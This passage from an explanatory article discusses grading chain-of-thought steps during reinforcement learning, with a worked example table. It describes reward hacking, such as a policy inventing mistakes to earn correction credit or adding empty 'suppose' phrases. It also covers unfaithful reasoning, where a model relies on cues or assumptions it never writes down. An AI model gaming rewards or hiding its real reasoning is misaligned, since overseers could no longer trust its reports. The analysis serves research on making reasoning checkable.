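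When Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the chain of thought during training, results improved on questions about a passage but got worse on open-ended ones. They suspected that the grader was treating tentative or retracted steps as final claims. They got more balanced results when they had the model summarise its reasoning and graded only the summary. This leaves the model free to explore, but it doesn't penalise unsupported assumptions that the summary omits.

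A grader could also judge a guess by whether the model marks it as a guess and what happens to it later. Suppositions are legitimate, so the fault lies in treating one as established. For the Marlow question, the grades might be:

| What the model writes | Grade |
|---|---|
| States that construction took three years and answers 38 | Penalty for the guess |
| States three years, then notices that the passage does not give this and drops it | Little or no penalty, and credit for the correction |
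| Supposes three years, then answers 38 without conditions | Penalty for the answer |
| Supposes three years and answers "38, if construction took three years" | No penalty |
| Supposes three years, then finds the real figure in another source | Credit for the check |

The grader has to read the whole attempt before it can grade the guess. This isn't a problem in reinforcement learning, which usually updates the policy after the attempt is complete, but it means the method can't be used to choose steps one at a time.

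The sizes of the rewards matter too. If a guess loses 1 point and its correction earns 1.5, a policy can gain half a point by inventing a mistake and fixing it. Guessing and retracting should therefore never earn more than avoiding the mistake. The word "suppose" should earn nothing by itself, or the policy could put it in front of every claim. For the same reason, "let me check" should earn credit only if an actual check follows, such as a quotation from the passage or a repeated calculation. None of the experiments above trained a policy with a rule like this, so its benefits are still unproven.

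### Assumptions that the model never writes down

Step feedback applies only to what a model writes, and the written reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) summarises two studies of this mismatch. Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can justify an answer that came from a cue the text never mentions. Another team, led by Chen, found that reasoning models only sometimes mention the hints that influenced them.

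A grader that reads only the text cannot reliably tell whether reasoning derives an answer or only appears to. As the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, both can earn the same reward. Penalising what a model writes can also teach it to leave out a statement while still relying on it. A fall in the number of unsupported steps therefore does not prove that the model makes fewer unsupported assumptions.

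Step feedback can still improve the text that people check. Lightman and colleagues argue that it makes reasoning easier to interpret because it encourages models to follow a process that people endorse. If every written step has support and the steps together establish the answer, a reader can accept the answer without knowing how the model found it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. In the Marlow case, no supported steps lead from the passage to 38, so a careful reader would notice the gap even if the model never mentioned three years.

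Penalising unsupported steps works best for calculations, proofs and questions about a given text, where the written steps can fully establish the answer. A medical recommendation usually involves weighing several considerations, and it could depend on an unstated assumption about the patient even if every sentence in its explanation is true and supported.
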